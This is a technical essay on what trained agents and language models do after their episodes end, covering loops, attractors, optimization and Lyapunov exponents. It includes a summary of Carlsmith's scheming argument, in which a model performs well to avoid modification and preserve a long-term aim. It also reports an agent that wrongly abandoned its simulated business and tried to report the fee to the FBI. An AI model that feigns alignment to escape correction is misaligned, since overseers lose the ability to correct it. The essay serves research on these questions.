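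They use a path-finding task to show how such an error can arise. A teacher takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The student can't tell which of five paths is correct, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14, and still returns to the start with probability 0.3. If both always take their most probable action, the teacher makes progress and the student returns to the start forever. The same thing happens to a robot that imitates a pause and never ends it.

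Sampling more randomly breaks many of these loops, but the student still gives the correct path too little probability. In tests on real models, students looped less at high randomness, but their responses were much longer than their teachers'. Even when no step is hard to learn, a model may favor the same wrong option each time it reaches a similar point. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because the model becomes more confident in continuing a pattern that already fills its recent text.

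In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logic puzzles. Open reasoning models looped in 15 to 62 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, looped in about 5 percent. On AIME problems, every model looped in 10 percent of cases or fewer, so the higher rates aren't typical of ordinary use.

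Many of the loops began when a model couldn't solve the problem but kept generating text. It wrote "But" and "Wait" more often and returned to the same ideas in different words, then began repeating whole sentences. Once the exact repetition started, the next token became almost certain, and the model's internal activity was nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues call the earlier stage a "semantic attractor", though they didn't test whether nearby texts lead into the same loop.

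Agents can get stuck in a similar way without repeating exact words. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. They define a *belief-trap region* as a set of mistaken beliefs that the agent never leaves and in which its expected progress is zero or negative. Their proof that agents can enter such a region assumes that errors in updating a belief grow as the belief moves further from the truth.

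A long stretch of useless questions can also spoil training, because the poor outcome counts against the good questions asked earlier. Zou and colleagues therefore stop a training run when the agent has ruled out too few possible solutions over several steps. This improved performance by up to 30 points and reduced token use by up to 34 percent. The cut-off helps here because it depends on what the agent is doing and not on the step count alone.

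When Setlur and colleagues stopped penalizing wrong answers in training, more of the model's responses ended in repeated text in runs longer than those it was trained on.

### Models left running with nothing to do

Conversations between two models have no natural ending, since each message prompts another reply. For its Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with open-ended instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the models soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

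The same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests in which the model had a task or role, so it doesn't occur only when instructions leave the topic open. But a conversation between two copies is unusual because any tendency of the model affects both sides. The result doesn't show that a single copy would move towards the same topics with a person or with no partner.

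An agent can also believe its task is over while work remains. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine in a long business simulation, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet expected a delivery too early, concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the fee continued. The model treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

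The researchers found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point when the model's memory filled up, so a full memory doesn't seem to be the main cause. Later models have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ran its business for a simulated year and turned $500 into about $5,500 on average. Profit over a year is a good test of whether an agent can keep working, but it shows little about what the agent would do after finishing, because there is always more to sell.

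An evaluator could test that directly by giving an agent a task with a clear end, confirming that it has succeeded, and continuing to send neutral messages without a new request. The evaluator would record whether the agent tries to stop, repeats finished work, invents new tasks or undoes its result. If the agent has a stop command, the evaluator should test it with and without that command, since otherwise a failure to stop may only mean that the agent had no way to do so.

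### Aims that extend beyond the episode

The behavior described so far could consist of habits that continue after training no longer shapes them. A model could also have goals that extend beyond the episode, which is a separate question. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly penalizes a model for failing to earn reward. The *intuitive episode* is the unit people would naturally call an episode, such as one conversation or one task.

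The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode can have different lengths. When a response that hits the cap scores zero, the incentivized episode ends at the cap. By contrast, the intuitive episode of the Hopper trained with partial-episode bootstrapping ended at the time-out, but training encouraged the policy to take later steps into account. Carlsmith therefore warns that developers shouldn't assume a model's incentives end where their software resets.

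Carlsmith gives two main ways training might produce an aim that concerns what happens after the incentivized episode. First, aims have no time limit by default. A model that learns to value working software may also value it next month, and training would create no pressure to correct this while the model sees no way to give up reward now for results later. Second, a model that understands its training could earn high reward because it has a long-term aim. It would perform well to avoid being changed and to gain more influence later, and training would reinforce that performance.

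There are also good reasons to doubt this. Whenever a model gives up reward now for something after the episode, training pushes against that choice. Developers can deliberately give the model chances to make this trade and penalize it when it does. A model can also do well with an aim that covers only the current task, without the extra reasoning about how good performance serves a distant goal. The main disagreement is over whether the correction comes early enough. Penalties can remove a long-term aim that a model acquires before it understands training, but a model that already understands training may behave well to avoid the penalties and so keep the aim.

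Carlsmith put the probability of scheming, which requires such an aim, at about 25 percent for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained with standard methods. This is a personal estimate based on arguments rather than measurements.

Long runs alone can't settle the question. A model that keeps working past its training length may just be repeating a useful habit, and one that stops at the cap may have learned only to write short answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise note that their own results don't show whether a model represents the cap at all. A more informative test would offer the model a choice between reward in the current episode and a larger benefit in a later one, and vary whether the model has reason to think its choice affects its training.

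## Choosing which system the question of convergence is about

Whether a trained policy converges to its goal can depend on what happens after an episode ends. Training software starts a new episode. In the formula for the return, the robot never leaves the goal once it arrives. A robot in use keeps operating after the point where a training episode would have ended. An evaluator must therefore choose one of these systems before testing for convergence.

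### What Flint's definition requires

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as a whole physical system, such as a robot together with its building. The system tends to move towards a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the later steps still bring it to the same answer.

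Flint doesn't count moving billiard balls, a satellite in orbit or a capped bottle of water as optimizing systems. The billiard balls also come to rest, but nudging one changes their final arrangement, so they have no small target set. A satellite pushed out of its orbit doesn't return to it. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

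A review posted with the essay points out that the requirement about disturbances is redundant if the system is still inside the basin after the disturbance. For example, carrying a robot from cell 4 of a corridor to cell 2 is the same test as starting it in cell 2.

### Reaching the target set and staying in it

Flint's definition describes a system moving "towards" the target set and doesn't explicitly require it to stay there. Other parts of the essay suggest that it should stay, because Flint equates the target set with an attractor and allows a system to loop through several states if all of them are in the set. Flint also gives a version limited to some time T, because every real system eventually runs out of power.

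*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which restates Flint's ideas for a simple grid world with fixed rules, gives the two readings separate names. A run *achieves* a property if at least one of its states has it, and *fixes* the property if every state from some step onwards has it. The paper defines robustness using achieving, the weaker condition. The two conditions are equivalent for a stable property, meaning that whenever a state has the property, the next state does too. Any property can be made stable by extending it to include every state that can follow from a state that has it.

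This addition can hide where a policy ends up, as the seven-cell corridor shows. The goal is cell 4, and all three policies step right in cells 1 to 3. Without endings, all three achieve the goal, but only the staying policy fixes it. To make the goal stable for the policy that runs on, we have to enlarge it to cells 4 to 7. It is then true that the robot stays in the target, but saying only that hides the fact that it ends up against the wall. An evaluator who cares about staying should keep the original target and require the policy to fix it.

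### Three systems from one policy

The same trained policy can be part of three different systems:

- *Absorbing*: the process stays in a terminal state forever once it gets there.
- *Reset loop*: each terminal state leads to the start of another episode.
- *Running on*: the episode has no ending, and the policy's next action determines what happens.

The table shows the long-run result in the corridor when the robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 3.

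| System | Staying policy | Alternating policy | Policy that runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | remains in cell 4 | remains in cell 4 | remains in cell 4 |
| Reset loop | repeats the trip to cell 4 | repeats the trip to cell 4 | repeats the trip to cell 4 |
| Running on | remains in cell 4 | alternates between cells 4 and 5 | remains in cell 7 |

The policies differ only in the last row because the first two systems ignore the action that the policy chooses in cell 4.

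In the absorbing system, the robot stays at the goal by definition, so converging to the goal means only reaching it, which the success rate already measures.

The absorbing system can still show how large each policy's basin is. From cells 5 to 7, the staying and alternating policies step left and reach the goal, so their basin is the whole corridor. The policy that runs on reaches the goal only from cells 1 to 4, and from cells 5 to 7 it ends at the wall.

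### Huang's theorem about the reset loop

Training joins the episodes into one endless process. Huang proves that, under two conditions, every policy has exactly one *stationary distribution* in this process, meaning a set of state probabilities that stays the same after one more step. In symbols, ρ = ρM, where ρ lists the state probabilities and M the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy.

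The first condition, *homogeneity*, is that the next episode's start state has the same probability distribution whichever terminal state the last episode ended in and whatever action the policy picks there. A robot arm that starts each attempt wherever the last one stopped doesn't meet this condition.

The second is *finiteness*, which requires that under every policy, episodes are certain to end and have a finite average length. Episodes that are certain to end can still have an infinite average length. For example, if an episode lasts 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average.

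A step limit guarantees that every episode ends. The corridor needs one because a policy that always steps left would otherwise press against the wall forever. Huang gives pole balancing without a time limit as another task that fails the condition, since a good policy may never drop the pole. With a step limit, the state also has to include the step count, as it does for a real deadline.

The proof relies on every episode returning the process to the same starting situation. From any state that occurs under the policy, the process can reach any other such state by finishing the current episode and visiting that state in the next. Episodes have a finite average length, so the average time between visits to a state is also finite. A standard theorem then gives a unique stationary distribution, in which the probability of a state is 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits to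 it.

### A loop of four states

Suppose every episode in the corridor starts in cell 1 and the policy steps right. The robot visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reset takes it back to cell 1. It can be in cell 2 only if it was in cell 1 one step earlier, so a stationary distribution must give these two cells the same probability. The same argument applies to each step around the loop, so all four cells have probability 1/4, and the robot spends a quarter of its time in each.

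But the probabilities don't converge to these values. A robot that starts in cell 1 is there at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and elsewhere at all other steps. Convergence also requires the process to be *aperiodic*, which means that its returns to a state aren't limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than 1. Huang shows that two possible episode lengths with no common divisor greater than 1 are enough to make the process aperiodic, if the reset counts as a step.

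If episodes start in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability, their lengths are 4 and 3. The robot's probability of being in each cell then converges to 1/7 for cell 1 and 2/7 for each of the other three. If episodes start in cell 1 or cell 3 instead, their lengths are 4 and 2. The robot then switches between odd and even cells at every step, so the probabilities never converge.

Huang observed both outcomes in simulated robots. The distribution of states settled after about two average episode lengths for Hopper and about 24 for Humanoid, but for HalfCheetah it fluctuated indefinitely. The theory predicts this fluctuation if all HalfCheetah episodes run to the same time limit.

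Huang fixes this by inserting a one-step pause before some episodes. An episode of n steps can then also take n + 1 steps, and n and n + 1 have no common divisor greater than 1. The pause doesn't change how the remaining time is divided among the real states. With random pauses that lasted almost as long as an average episode, the distributions for Humanoid and HalfCheetah settled within three average episode lengths.

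### Why a stationary distribution is no evidence of an aim

The theorem covers every policy, including one that has learned nothing. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 and steps left or right at random until it reaches cell 4, with a step limit so long that the robot almost never reaches it. Reaching the goal takes 12 steps on average, and the reset takes one more. The robot spends 6/13 of its time in cell 1, 4/13 in cell 2, 2/13 in cell 3 and 1/13 in cell 4.

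These probabilities do converge, because the random moves produce episodes of different lengths. So in this system the random policy converges to its stationary distribution, but the policy that heads straight for the goal doesn't. Neither having a stationary distribution nor converging to it is evidence that a policy has an aim.

The stationary distribution does reflect how fast a policy reaches the goal. Huang's results imply that a state's share of the time equals its average number of visits per episode divided by the average episode length. Both policies visit the goal once per episode, so the goal's share is 1/4 for the direct policy and 1/13 for the random one. The share does not show whether a policy stays at the goal, since it is 1/4 for the staying policy, the alternating policy and the policy that runs on.

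The loop can also look like an optimizing system with the wrong target. Wherever somebody puts the robot, it will soon be back in cell 1, because each episode ends and the next one starts there. If an optimizing system only has to reach its target set, cell 1 qualifies as a target even under the random policy, although the reset brings the robot back.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, describes a related difficulty with *ergodic* systems, in which all runs eventually spread out over the same states. It concludes that optimization in such systems can be a temporary property of a run. In the reset loop, for example, the direct policy takes the robot to the goal within one episode, but over many episodes the robot's average time in each cell doesn't depend on where it started.

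### The environment without an ending

When the environment keeps running, a policy may have more than one long-run outcome. A fourth policy steps right in cells 1 to 3, stays in cell 4 and steps right in cells 5 to 7. It has a perfect training record, but the robot stops at either the goal or the wall, depending on where it starts. Each stopping place gives a stationary distribution, and any mixture of these two distributions is also stationary.

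Huang notes that researchers who study tasks without episodes usually assume a unique long-run distribution. Such a distribution requires some states to keep recurring. Resets guarantee this recurrence in episodic training, but without resets it depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics.

The physics can change the result even if the policy stays the same. If the wall after cell 7 were an open stairwell, the policy that keeps going would send the robot down the stairs. The training data would be the same in both buildings, because no episode went past cell 4.

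As in any extended run, the evaluator removes only the endings that training imposed, so a fall the robot can't get up from is still absorbing. The claim should also specify a period, like the time T in Flint's version. If the ending removed was a time-out, this period has to be longer than the training horizon.

### Choosing among the three systems

The choice should depend on what the evaluator wants to know and on what will follow an ending when the policy is in use.

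The absorbing system suits a robot that powers down in its dock or a program that prints an answer and exits. The usual value estimates also assume this system, so anyone checking whether a policy is optimal for its episodic task needs it. However, it assumes that the state stays where the episode ended, so it can't show whether the policy would keep it there.

The reset loop describes where training data come from, and it is the right system for a policy that will also be reset in use. For example, a game-playing program starts each match from the same position, and a sorting machine may receive every item in the same place. The loop gives the average reward per step, which equals the average reward per episode divided by the average episode length. The reset loop is a poor choice for a robot that has to deal with the consequences of its last attempt.

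The system that keeps running past the end of an episode is the right one to study for a robot that nobody switches off or resets, and for any claim about what a policy would do if left alone. This takes more work, because training logs aren't enough to determine whether the system converges, and the environment needs rules for what happens after the policy reaches the goal.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar choices affect whether something counts as an agent. The observer has to decide where the agent's boundary lies, which variables may count as causes of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature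 of the system.

This objection is weak when applied to convergence. Once an evaluator has specified the system, the starting states and the target set, the question of whether the robot stays in cell 4 has one answer, which anyone can check. Two evaluators who disagree about the alternating policy may both be right if one studied the absorbing system and the other studied the system that keeps running after the episode ends.

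### Targets chosen after the fact

One objection to Flint's definition is that every process ends up doing something, and an observer can always call that its target. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *seq rerun aiming at the target* gives the example of gravity, which isn't very powerful at minimizing the distance between masses but is very powerful at making them follow exactly the paths they do follow. On this view, a measurement of optimization mostly shows how well the observer's chosen target fits the process. Abel and colleagues make the same point with a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, since an observer can say that its goal is 20 degrees.

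Requiring a broad basin answers much of this, because a single run can't establish a target set. If an observer names the final arrangement of some billiard balls as the target, moving one ball on the next run will probably produce a different arrangement. With a trained policy, the evaluator can specify the target, starting states and disturbances before the extended run.

Some uninteresting targets pass even this test. Under the policy that runs on, the robot reaches cell 7 from every cell and after every push. So the corridor and this policy together meet Flint's definition, with the wall as the target. *Defining optimization* counts systems with attractors, such as this one, as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. That is reasonable, but it means that convergence to the wall is not evidence that the policy represents the wall as a goal.

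Changing the task gives better evidence. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a very small change gives it a different target set. A policy that takes the goal's coordinates as input should go to cell 6 when given cell 6, whereas a ball in a valley has no such input. The review of Flint's essay adds that an agent can steer many environments towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If the corridor were three cells longer, the policy that keeps moving would presumably take the robot to cell 10, while a staying policy would still leave it at cell 4.

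Dovetail also uses a definition without a target set, in which a system optimizes if its trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. This suits aims with no final state, such as earning as much money as possible. The evaluator still has to choose the ordering in advance, because any run that never revisits a state goes up some ordering.

### How to measure the target set and the basin

A second objection is that Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but gives no measure of size. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* also leaves the measure open. Its candidates include the number of states in the set and the set's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Kolmogorov complexity would make an arbitrary list of final states count as large, but there is no general method for computing it.

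A count of states depends on how we describe them. The goal, cell 4, is one of seven cells in the corridor. If a sensor distinguishes 100 positions within that cell but only one in each of the others, the goal makes up 100 of 106 states, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed. If position is a continuous number, the goal and the corridor both contain infinitely many states.

*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that counting states implicitly treats them all as equally likely, and proposes measuring the size of a set by its probability instead. A system's arrival in the target set isn't optimization if it was likely to end up there anyway.

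This reply works well for the corridor. Suppose an evaluator places the robot in one of the seven cells at random and removes the endings. The robot has a 1/7, or 14 percent, chance of starting at the goal. In the long run, it spends all of its time there under the staying policy, half under the alternating policy and none under the policy that runs on. Under a policy that always steps left or right at random, the long-run share is still 14 percent.

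The evaluator has to choose the probability of each starting state, and a poor choice can make a useless policy look good. If 90 percent of the runs began in cell 4, the goal, a policy that never moved would spend 90 percent of its time at the goal. The evaluator should report the distribution of starting states and the score of a policy that does nothing.

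## Testing whether the long-run behavior is an attractor

A robot that spends a long test near its goal may be steering back whenever it drifts away, or it may be drifting past so slowly that the test ends before it leaves. The policy draws the robot to its goal only in the first case, and watching where the robot spends its time is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Types of long-run behavior

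If the policy always takes its preferred action and the environment has no randomness, the closed loop is a rule that turns each state into the next one. Such a system can settle into several kinds of behavior:

- A *fixed point* is a state that leads to itself, such as a robot at rest in its dock.
- A *limit cycle* is a loop that nearby trajectories approach, such as a steady gait.
- A *chaotic attractor* is a bounded region in which trajectories keep moving without repeating, and tiny differences between them grow quickly.

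Whatever the system does before it settles is a *transient*.

All three kinds appear in the *logistic map*, s′ = ms(1 − s), where s is a number between 0 and 1 and m is a constant. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses this map as a standard example of chaos. With m = 2.5, s settles at 0.6. With m = 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. With m = 4, it wanders over the whole range, and two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth are unrelated after about 20 steps. Yet almost every run spends the same share of its time in each part of the range, for example about 20 percent below 0.1. Similarly, a robot's goal occupancy can be predictable even when its position at a given step is not.

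In a world with finitely many states, a deterministic policy must eventually revisit a state and then repeat itself, so every run is expected to end in a fixed point or a cycle. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) uses this fact to trace every start on an 8-by-8 grid to its final loop. Twenty policies trained the same way reached their goals from 26 to 67 percent of starts, depending on the policy. Some goals failed because runs from distant starts ended in another fixed point or cycle. However, the paper treats the goal as absorbing, so the goal counts as a fixed point regardless of what the policy would do there.

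### Reaching, staying and returning

Mathematicians don't agree on what an attractor is. The *Strange attractor* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics requires that nearby trajectories converge to the attractor and that trajectories starting very close to it stay close. Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) drops the second requirement.

One of Milnor's examples shows the difference. A point at angle θ on a circle moves forward by 1 − cos θ radians at each step. It stands still at angle 0 and moves forward everywhere else, so it approaches 0 from every start. But a small push past 0 sends it around the whole circle before it comes back. If the push is 0.1 radians, the point moves only 0.005 radians on the next step, so a short test would suggest that it stays where it is. An evaluator who cares what a robot does between leaving its goal and returning should use the stricter definition.

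Milnor also requires that no smaller set attract the same starts. This prevents an evaluator from enlarging the goal until the policy stays in it. Under the policy that continues to the wall of the seven-cell corridor, the attractor is cell 7 alone, not cells 4 to 7.

A policy that reaches its goal may not stay there, and even if it does, it may not return after a push. We can see this in the corridor by adding an idle policy, which steps right in cells 1 to 3 and stays where it is in all other cells. The table shows what each policy does without episode endings, and what it does after someone moves the robot from the goal (cell 4) to cell 5.

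| Policy | Reaches the goal from cell 1 | Stays there | After the move to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | yes | yes | returns and stays |
| Idle | yes | yes | remains in cell 5 |
| Alternating | yes | no | returns, then leaves again |
| Running on | yes | no | ends up at the wall |

All four policies have a perfect training record, but only the staying policy makes the goal an attractor. The alternating policy's attractor is the cycle between cells 4 and 5.

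Dash offers a quick check for returning, called *local goal support*, which is the share of neighboring cells from which the policy steps straight into the goal. If it is zero, the policy can never reach the goal from anywhere else. On the 8-by-8 grid, about 92 percent of goals with support of one half or less had low success, and about 93 percent of all low-success goals had support in that range. The check doesn't test staying, since the alternating policy has full support in the corridor but doesn't stay at the goal.

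### The tests in order

The evaluator first checks whether the trajectory keeps returning to the same set of states. For a walking robot, this is easiest with one snapshot per gait cycle, taken when the left foot lands, because a perfectly steady gait gives the same snapshot every time. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, did this with a simulated two-legged robot trained with PPO. They left out the robot's forward position, which keeps growing as long as it walks. Over 250 gait cycles on flat ground, they found no repeating pattern, but the snapshots stayed within a bounded region and the robot didn't fall. A chaotic gait like this one passes the test if the evaluator checks for return to a region, but not if the evaluator checks for return to a single loop.

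The next test is whether nearby starting states lead to the same long-run set of states. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test for a policy that balances a pendulum on a cart. The policy stabilized the pendulum from about 33 percent of 80,979 starting states in the simplified model it had trained on, and from about 20 percent in a model of the laboratory equipment. The basin of attraction therefore depends on both the policy and its environment. The starting states were concentrated at the outer edge of the basin, so the percentages probably understate how often the policy would succeed from ordinary ones.

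When many runs finish close together, the evaluator has to check that they have settled. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) start new runs from each place where many runs finish and count how many reach the goal. In a maze with a U-shaped wall, the crowded places outside the goal together had 1.23 times the density of the goal's peak. When they weighted each place by the share of new runs that failed to escape, the figure fell to 0.07, so most of the crowding was transient. For a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, the figure was 3.9 with and without the weighting, which suggests real traps. The spacecraft analysis covered only starts with no speed or tilt, and it counted a run as escaped as soon as it touched the goal, so it didn't test whether runs stayed there.

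Next, the evaluator pushes a system that has already settled. For a policy with memory, this differs from a new start, which usually clears the memory. Li and colleagues therefore disturbed the environment and the memory of their recurrent policies separately, and the policies returned to their loops in both cases. The evaluator can estimate the distance to the edge of the basin by increasing the push until the system no longer returns.

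Finally, the evaluator lengthens the run. For an attractor, the share of time spent in or near the set should level off as the run gets longer, while for a transient it keeps decreasing. The Humanoid that reached its target, stood there for the required 32 steps and then fell would pass a short version of the earlier checks but fail this one.

These tests only sample the possible starts. To cover all of them, an engineer can look for a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trains such a function together with the policy, under conditions that guarantee convergence to the goal from every start in a certain region. In the corridor, the distance from cell 4 is a Lyapunov function for the staying policy but not for the alternating policy, because the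 distance rises from 0 to 1 whenever the robot leaves the goal. The paper's guarantee applies to a neural-network model of the physical system, so the real machine still needs testing.

### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

The *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures how fast nearby trajectories separate or come together. For a very small gap between two starts,

gap after t steps ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

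The trajectories converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive, in which case predictions become useless after a few multiples of 1/λ steps. In the logistic map with m = 2.5, the gap between trajectories halves at each step near the fixed point, so λ is about −0.69. With m = 4, the gap doubles on average, so λ is about 0.69. A state with many dimensions has one exponent per dimension, and the maximal exponent describes the direction in which gaps grow fastest.

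Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the exponents by following small displacements, each initially of size 0.0001, for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they record how much each displacement has grown and shrink it back to its original size, because a large displacement would stop growing and distort the estimate. They also keep the displacements at right angles, since otherwise all of them would turn towards the direction of fastest growth. If a displacement grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in ten steps, its growth rate over that interval is ln(5)/10, or about 0.16 per step. The exponent is the average of these rates over all the intervals.

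An exponent of zero means that gaps neither grow nor shrink exponentially. If somebody moves a walking robot one centimeter forward on level ground, it will still be one centimeter ahead a minute later, however stable its gait is. The effect of a push that advances the gait's timing can last in the same way, so MathWorld associates limit cycles with an exponent of zero. Li and colleagues measured negative exponents for their memory loops over 1,000 steps, and positive ones for untrained networks. In their experiment, the resets supplied a rhythm that could bring a disturbed memory back into step.

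The exponent describes only very small gaps, so it can't show how large a basin is. Estimates from short runs can also be positive even when trajectories eventually converge. Nasir and Zenati found a maximum of 0.72 per step over 20 steps for a pendulum policy, although all the trajectories they analyzed ended in the upright position. By their formula, two starting states would have to be within 0.00000003 of each other to guarantee a gap below 0.05 after 20 steps.

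### Chaotic policies with high rewards

Young and Pugeault measured these exponents for trained policies in seven simulated tasks. In Pointmass, the policy moves a point to a target. In Cartpole Balance and Cartpole Swingup, it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Walker Stand, Walker Walk and Walker Run use a two-legged robot, and Cheetah Run uses a two-dimensional running robot. For each task, the researchers trained three policies with each of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains on the model's predictions. They also tested a controller that does nothing. They averaged the exponents over 20 starts per policy.

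With the passive controller, the maximal exponent was zero in every task, so the trained policies caused any separation or convergence. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on Pointmass and both Cartpole tasks, where the reward is highest at a fixed location. Dreamer V3 had small positive exponents on the same tasks. All three methods had positive exponents on the Walker and Cheetah tasks. The table shows the results for Dreamer V3, with a maximum reward of 1,000. The last column is for a version that Young and Pugeault trained with a penalty on diverging predictions.

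| Task | Reward | Exponent | Exponent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The Cartpole Balance policy earned almost the maximum reward without settling to a point. Its trajectories kept orbiting within a high-reward region, and two that began 0.0001 apart later followed very different paths. The exponent was highest in Walker Stand, where the robot only has to stand, so even a policy that stands almost perfectly may never come to rest.

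Young and Pugeault conclude that the trajectories lie on chaotic attractors, because the largest exponent is positive and the sum of the exponents is negative. A negative sum shows that a small volume of states shrinks, but it doesn't show that trajectories stay in a bounded region. For example, if one coordinate doubles at every step and another shrinks tenfold, the sum is negative but the first coordinate still grows without limit. The evaluator has to check boundedness separately, leaving out quantities such as forward position that are supposed to grow. The runs also lasted only 1,000 steps, the standard episode length for these tasks, so they don't show how the policies behave after that.

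The penalty reduced the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one. It also improved rewards in four of six tasks when the researchers added noise to the policy's observations.

### Targets defined by states and by reward

Whether the Cartpole policy converges depends on how the evaluator defines the target. The policy fails if the target is a single state, with the cart at rest and the pole exactly upright, but it may pass if the target is a small region around that state. It can also meet a target defined by reward. Young and Pugeault applied the same measure to the sequence of rewards and found negative exponents in all three simple tasks, which means the rewards of nearby runs converged even when their states didn't.

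In the Walker and Cheetah tasks, the rewards diverged too. Changing the Walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps. The policy did well on average, but some of these almost identical starts led to much lower total rewards. Even the claim that such a policy settles at a high reward is incomplete without how often it does so and for how long.

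Young and Pugeault (2026) argue in *GIFT* that a policy converges only if the reward constrains every dimension of the state, and they attribute the chaos to the dimensions left unconstrained. The reward for Humanoid Walk depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the limbs can move in many ways without affecting it. An evaluator who wants to know what training favored should therefore define the target by those three quantities. If the exact posture matters, the target must also include the limbs, but the original reward gives little reason to expect the policy to converge to that target.

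To make policies more stable, they recorded 128 runs of a trained policy and chose the one with the highest reward. They then trained the policy to follow that run, with a reward that was highest when the next observation matched the next point of the recording. For SAC on Humanoid Walk, this reduced the exponent from 0.192 to 0.003, while the task reward rose from 920 to 940. A gap of 0.0001 would take about 48 steps to grow to 1 at the old rate and about 2,700 at the new one. The original policy's instability had sometimes made the robot fall. All the exponents in the study were still above zero, and for PPO on Walker Walk the average exponent rose slightly.

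A low exponent can also come from a policy that fails. On Humanoid Stand, the PPO policy had a lower exponent than the SAC policy (0.012 versus 0.065) but earned only 84 points, compared with 937 for SAC. A robot lying on the floor is probably hard to disturb. The exponent is useful only alongside a check of where the trajectories end up.

### Tasks where failure is always possible

In some tasks, a robot works well for a long time but is certain to fail eventually. Suppose that at each step, an upright robot stays upright with probability 0.99 and tilts with probability 0.01. A tilted robot recovers with probability 0.5, stays tilted with probability 0.49 and falls with probability 0.01. A fallen robot can't get up.

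Every run ends in a fall if it continues long enough, so strictly speaking the fallen state is the only attractor. This fact is of little use to an engineer planning to run the robot for an hour, who needs to know how it behaves before it falls and how long it stays upright.

Let u and v be the shares of surviving runs in which the robot is upright and tilted. After one more step, 0.99u + 0.5v are upright and 0.01u + 0.49v are tilted. The mixture has settled when both have shrunk by the same factor, here called μ:

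0.99u + 0.5v = μu

0.01u + 0.49v = μv

These equations have a solution with positive shares only when μ is about 0.99981, the *leading eigenvalue*. The shares are then 98.1 percent upright and 1.9 percent tilted. This mixture is the *quasi-stationary distribution*, the distribution of states among runs that have not yet failed.

At each step, 1 percent of the tilted robots fall. These are 0.019 percent of all survivors, a fraction equal to 1 − μ. The mean lifetime is 1/(1 − μ), or about 5,200 steps. A robot survives 1,000 steps with probability μ^1000, about 82 percent, and 10,000 steps with probability about 15 percent. A single run of 1,000 steps will therefore usually look the same as one from a robot that never falls.

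A second eigenvalue is about 0.48, so any difference from the settled mixture shrinks by about half at each step. After ten steps, a surviving robot that started tilted is practically indistinguishable from one that started upright. The robot settles into this mixture thousands of steps before it is likely to fall.

A process may fail before it settles. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) compares the speeds of settling and extinction in a simulated population of up to 100 animals that a catastrophe can wipe out at any moment. When the catastrophe was rare, the population settled while its chance of survival was still close to 100 percent. When it was frequent, fewer than one population in a million would have survived long enough to settle, so nobody is likely to observe the quasi-stationary distribution even though it exists.

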